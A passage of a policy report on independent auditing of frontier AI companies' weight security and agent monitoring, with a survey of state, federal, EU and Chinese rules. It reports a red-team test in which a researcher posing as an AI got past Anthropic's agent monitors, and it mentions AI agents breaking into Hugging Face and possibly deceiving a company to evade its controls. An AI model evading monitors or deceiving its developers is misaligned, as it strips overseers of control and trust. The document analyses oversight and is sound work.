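- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
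- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A company could deceive an assessor about the security of its weights by showing one well-guarded store and not disclosing another. Until the highest level is feasible, even a careful auditor has to rely partly on the company's honesty.

The findings would also need an expiry condition, since a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, an administrator could remove a two-person rule the day after the assessor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic deep reviews with continuous automated checks and extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes. They designed the scheme for closed models, and only part of it applies to models with public weights, such as those DeepSeek has released. Many of the same questions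 would still apply to DeepSeek's unreleased models.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. xAI and DeepSeek did not take part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models. METR found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

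Part of the work received the highest level of outside checking. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught a model planning it. Anthropic's monitoring has had a more demanding outside check than most of the protections the company describes in its own documents, but the test did not examine who can copy the model weights.

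Because xAI and DeepSeek are absent, they lack a form of outside evidence that Meta has. Their absence does not show that either company refused to take part or monitors its agents less.

METR sees the project as a model for assessments that companies could repeat regularly. METR has since worked with individual companies, including on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was also investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

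### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator with such access could in principle reach every step of the ladder.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe training and speak with staff. In October, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

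OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Relevance to internal security |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring of models in internal use |
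| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and the quality of its monitors | Monitoring |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Indirect |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Indirect |

None of these four assessments covers who can copy OpenAI's weights. If they all go well, the public will know more about how OpenAI monitors its models, but the main evidence for its multiparty control will still be the company's own statements.

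The access is also narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working inside OpenAI for four months under agreed limits. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, although Apollo Research can suggest others (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else there who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

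Assessors may also be unable to publish what they learn in interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently. If an engineer told the assessors that one administrator could switch off a monitor, they would have to find the setting themselves or ask OpenAI to confirm the account before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, they could still report that and explain how it limited their conclusions.

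### The developers' objections

An assessor with access to a company's systems is also an insider, and each one a developer admits adds an account that an attacker could take over. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google, one of the companies that assessors would examine, helped to pay for the project.

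The RUSI report identifies seven risks from outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that persists for too long

Hurel and colleagues use an Access–Risk Matrix to rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending requests to reaching the computing infrastructure. They then propose technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, they recommend making access temporary and giving evaluators only the data they need. The framework covers closed models and leaves out access by regulators.

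Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about leaks. They acknowledge that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model in a cyberattack or carry knowledge from one company to another. But they think developers can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

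Trade secrets have caused the sharpest dispute. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and did not seek approval over the full text.

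This objection is fairly weak for the claim about weights. To find out who can copy a file, an assessor needs to see the permissions and logs but doesn't need to open the file. A dummy file is enough to test whether someone can make a copy. Assessors who study how a company trains its models need far more sensitive information.

The danger of helping attackers is more serious, because a detailed account of a company's defences would be useful to a thief. But the public does not need the details. An assessor could publish the conclusion, the methods in outline and the limits of the work, and give the full report to the company's board, as Brundage and colleagues propose. An assessor who finds a way around the approvals should also wait to publish it until the company has fixed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for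 assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has a fixed limit, since a slow repair could otherwise keep the finding secret indefinitely.

Assessments also take up staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, accompany visitors and answer questions, and the people best able to do this are often the security engineers the company can least spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using common standards so that each assessment does not begin with a long negotiation. A repeat review of weight access should also take less staff time than the first, since much of the comparison between permissions and logs can run automatically.

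### Assessors who need an invitation

An assessor invited by a company can lose access by displeasing it. METR and Redwood Research faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

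Financial ties can create the same pressure. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators argue in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditor.

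Employees may hesitate to talk to assessors if they fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make a colleague who knows about a flaw in the approval system less willing to mention it to an assessor.

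Assessments by invitation may also reveal little about the companies with the weakest security. A developer with good security can expect a favourable report, while one whose engineers can all copy the weights has good reason to put off the visit. Meta's participation in METR's assessment shows that less forthcoming companies do sometimes accept. xAI, under the name SpaceXAI, also signed a voluntary White House document in September that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The document does not specify how such reviews should work, so xAI could keep the promise without letting anyone check who has access to Grok's weights. DeepSeek did not sign the document.

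## What laws and agreements require

A law can require a company to admit an assessor it would never invite. Illinois is the only American state that has passed such a law for frontier developers, and its audits begin in 2028. Most other rules let developers explain their security in their own words.

Laws can place three kinds of security duty on a developer: to describe its security, to meet a standard, or to be inspected. A developer that only has to publish a description of how it protects its weights need not mention a two-person rule for copying them, or even have one. A standard could require the rule, and an inspection would let an outsider check whether it works. If there is a standard but no inspection, compliance depends on the company's honesty, and an inspector with no standard to apply can only check whether the company does what it promised.

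The table shows the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Duty concerning weights | Who checks | Who sees the result | Meta, xAI and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Describe security and follow the description | Attorney general, through lawsuits | The public sees the framework; a state agency sees reports on internal use | Meta and xAI very probably covered; DeepSeek unclear |
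| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Attorney general | The public sees the safety protocols | As for SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Describe security and undergo yearly audits | An auditor the developer hires | The law sets rules for publishing audit results | As for SB 53 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for developers | Recognised verifiers and registered auditors, when a developer uses them | Depends on the assessment | None obliged to hire one |
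| EU AI Act | Meet a general standard of "adequate" protection | European Commission | Mainly the Commission | Any that offers a large enough model in the EU |
| White House accord | None specific to weights; voluntary | An auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | Meta and xAI signed; DeepSeek did not |
| Chinese law | General network security | Chinese authorities | Mainly the authorities | DeepSeek covered |

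### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. Two of these are how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

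The act names no companies. Meta's revenue is far above the threshold, and xAI's revenue is counted with that of its parent, SpaceX. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, but a company competing near the frontier in 2026 has very probably passed 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether DeepSeek has. V3 probably used far fewer, given the reported $5.6 million cost of its final training run, but DeepSeek's newer models could have passed 10^26.

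A covered developer must now say something about how it protects weights from its own staff. xAI published a new framework at the end of December 2025, days before the act took effect, so the law may be responsible for some of what outsiders now know about xAI. But each developer chooses its own practices and how much detail to give, and it can leave out whether a second person has to approve a copy of the weights. The duty covers only unreleased weights, so it ends for each model once the developer publishes that model's weights.

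SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The act was not yet in force when a journalist reported in autumn 2025 that xAI had ignored its published safety policy, but a similar lapse today could lead to a penalty. The requirement also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise of two approvals for every copy than a promise of "layered defenses", the phrase Meta uses in its Muse Spark report.

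The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes public claims somewhat more credible. In the earlier example where few companies with multiparty control mentioned it, a company's claim to have it raised an outsider's estimate of the probability that it did from 50% to about 67%. If the threat of a lawsuit halved the number of false claims, the same claim would raise the estimate to 80%.

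A developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A marked redaction is more useful to outsiders than an unmarked omission because it shows that the company had something to write there.

### What California learns about internal use and theft

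Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The act requires more than Meta volunteered in its framework, where it promises authorities such a summary only "as appropriate".

The public does not see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires the office to limit access to staff who need them. The office must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the act does not require it to review the summaries on internal use. The act also does not give the office a right to enter a developer's premises or examine its systems.

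The rule on reporting incidents has a large gap for theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an engineer copied a model and sold it to a foreign government, which kept it for later use, the developer would have nothing to report under this part of the definition because nobody had been hurt.

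The Hugging Face attack may also have fallen outside the act's definition of a reportable incident. It caused no known deaths, and the act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the attack if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and had done so in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether either condition was met.

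Employees can fill some of these gaps. The act's special whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, defined more broadly here to include weight thefts that cause only property damage. A storage administrator who knows a way around the approval system may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

### New York and Illinois

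New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The act requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. The word "operating" may extend the act to models whose makers have no office in New York, including DeepSeek's models if they meet the computing threshold.

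The amendment brought the act closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Delaying a model by several weeks to improve security may cost it far more than the fine.

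Illinois added inspection with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act also requires developers to publish a framework covering cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from internal use (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Developers must also report to the state's emergency management agency on their internal use of frontier models. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)).

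Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the yearly independent audit as the main advance on earlier laws, which rely on companies' own documents and reports. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor examines whether the developer complies. For weights, compliance will depend heavily on what the developer has written in its framework. If the framework contains a two-person rule, the auditor can ask to see the permissions and logs. If the developer promises only to restrict access, it might pass even if one engineer can copy all the weights.

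Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Anthropic's earliest date for automating the work of large research teams is early 2027. If that date proves right, the models that most need protection will have been in use for about a year before the law requires an audit of the companies that hold them.

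### California's auditors

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditing AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

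A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended on 18 November that California close this gap by setting baseline safety and security standards and requiring independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would combine all three kinds of duty, but it needs new legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December.

Some of the panel's proposals aim to make assessors less dependent on the companies that invite them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license auditors and might assign them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. If the state assigned auditors, they would not lose their next contract for reporting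 problems. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a loose standard. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. It applies to companies that put such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it can cover Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

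A company can show that it complies by using a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter calls for signatories to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. xAI uses the same term in its promise to document a "Security Goal". The chapter also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, on the reasoning that stealing the weaker model would then add little danger.

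Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek was not among the initial signatories. The act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a large developer, that would be far more than California's $1 million. Much of what companies tell the Commission is confidential, so European officials may eventually know whether Meta has a two-person rule without the public finding out.

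### The White House accord

US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary measures. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord focuses largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

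The accord's deadlines date from 3 December, when administration officials met company representatives. The companies promised that by 31 December each would have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

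The controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. This is relevant to the monitoring of internal agents, about which xAI has disclosed nothing and Meta little more than plans. None of the milestones CNA reports concerns who can copy model weights. Outsiders can at least check whether Meta and xAI announce an auditor by the end of the year, and ask how much of each company its auditor may examine.

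The administration also has a voluntary programme for testing models. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to write a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered and could not tell whether it included questions about protecting weights.

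In October, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents undermine an operator's controls during training or testing. The agencies advise developers, for example, to watch for unexpected activity and to confirm that an incident is contained before letting agents resume work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices are fairly specific about the failures of July 2026, but developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

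### China

China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern what a service shows the public. The interim measures of 2023 apply to services offered to people in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They cover DeepSeek's chatbot but not the company's internal use of an unreleased model.

China's general cybersecurity law does cover a company's internal security. It requires network operators to assign responsibility for security, take measures against intrusion and keep network logs for at least six months. Under a graded protection scheme, accredited assessors regularly test more important systems. This is a form of mandatory inspection, though lawmakers did not design it for model weights or AI agents. DeepSeek already had these duties in January 2025, when it left a database open to anyone on the internet.

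The industry commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024 are voluntary, so they add nothing binding to these duties.

### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would replace voluntary measures with binding ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, addresses theft most directly. It would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would publish the levels within six months.

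Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. An examiner with these powers would not need the company's permission to run the authorised test described earlier, in which someone tries to export a dummy copy of the weights.

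Other proposals cover parts of this ground:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency examine models for dangerous capabilities before release. Internal use could begin before that review.
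- Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write measurable standards, with an independent audit before a model's release (Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026)).
- Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

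Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). This would make what he voluntarily promised in September a legal duty for Anthropic and its competitors.

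A federal law's effect on state laws could matter as much as its own requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a weak federal audit rule could displace the Illinois one before the first audit takes place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

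Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks protecting model weights from foreign theft is among the measures with enough support in both parties to reach those totals.

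### The case for stronger rules

Disclosure laws let each developer decide how much protection is enough. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The public record on weights fits that description, because under SB 53 Meta and xAI can each publish a page about protecting weights without making clear whether one employee could take them.

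Competition is another reason to have a rule that covers every developer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that delays alone falls behind, but if every developer had to do similar work, their ranking would stay much the same. The developers with the weakest security would have the most work to do.

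Wiblin adds that the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies, though no public evidence establishes this. The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring, because a developer may not notice a theft, and SB 53 doesn't require it to report one if nobody is hurt.

### The case against

Binding rules would cost money and take up the time of scarce security engineers. The revenue thresholds in the state laws spare small companies, and a repeat review of access to weights is fairly cheap. Proposals that would require particular buildings, hardware or isolated networks are more expensive, and could also slow research at companies that already protect their weights well.

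Inspections can cause leaks. A state office that holds every large developer's internal risk summaries is an attractive target, and Illinois will soon hold a second set. Embedded federal examiners with full access would add to the insider risk, as private assessors do, although anyone checking weight security would not need access to the weights themselves.

A rule can also lock in a poor standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. Recent history supports some caution. Had a 2024 law copied RAND's recommendations on theft, it would have done little to stop agents from breaking into Hugging Face two years later. Auditing has the same difficulty. *Can independent AI auditors keep up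 with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) points out that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

This objection is much stronger for some rules than for others. Nobody yet knows the best way to monitor thousands of AI agents, so a detailed legal standard for it would probably become outdated. But two-person approval for access to model weights is an established technique, so requiring it would carry little risk of locking in a mistake, provided the law also covered administrators and emergency bypasses.

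Finally, American rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers. California's attorney general could sue DeepSeek but would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with few or no assets in the state, and American examiners are unlikely to get into its offices. A ban on its services would not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded. According to MeriTalk, a bill introduced in October would keep Chinese open-weight models off American government devices. That would reduce the government's exposure but reveal nothing about DeepSeek's internal security.

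Preventing the theft of model weights would protect the American lead, because a Chinese developer that obtained an American company's weights would gain a leading model without paying to train it. This casts doubt on opponents' inference that strict rules would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on, at least for rules about theft. Meta and xAI, two of the three companies whose protections are least known, are also subject to American law.
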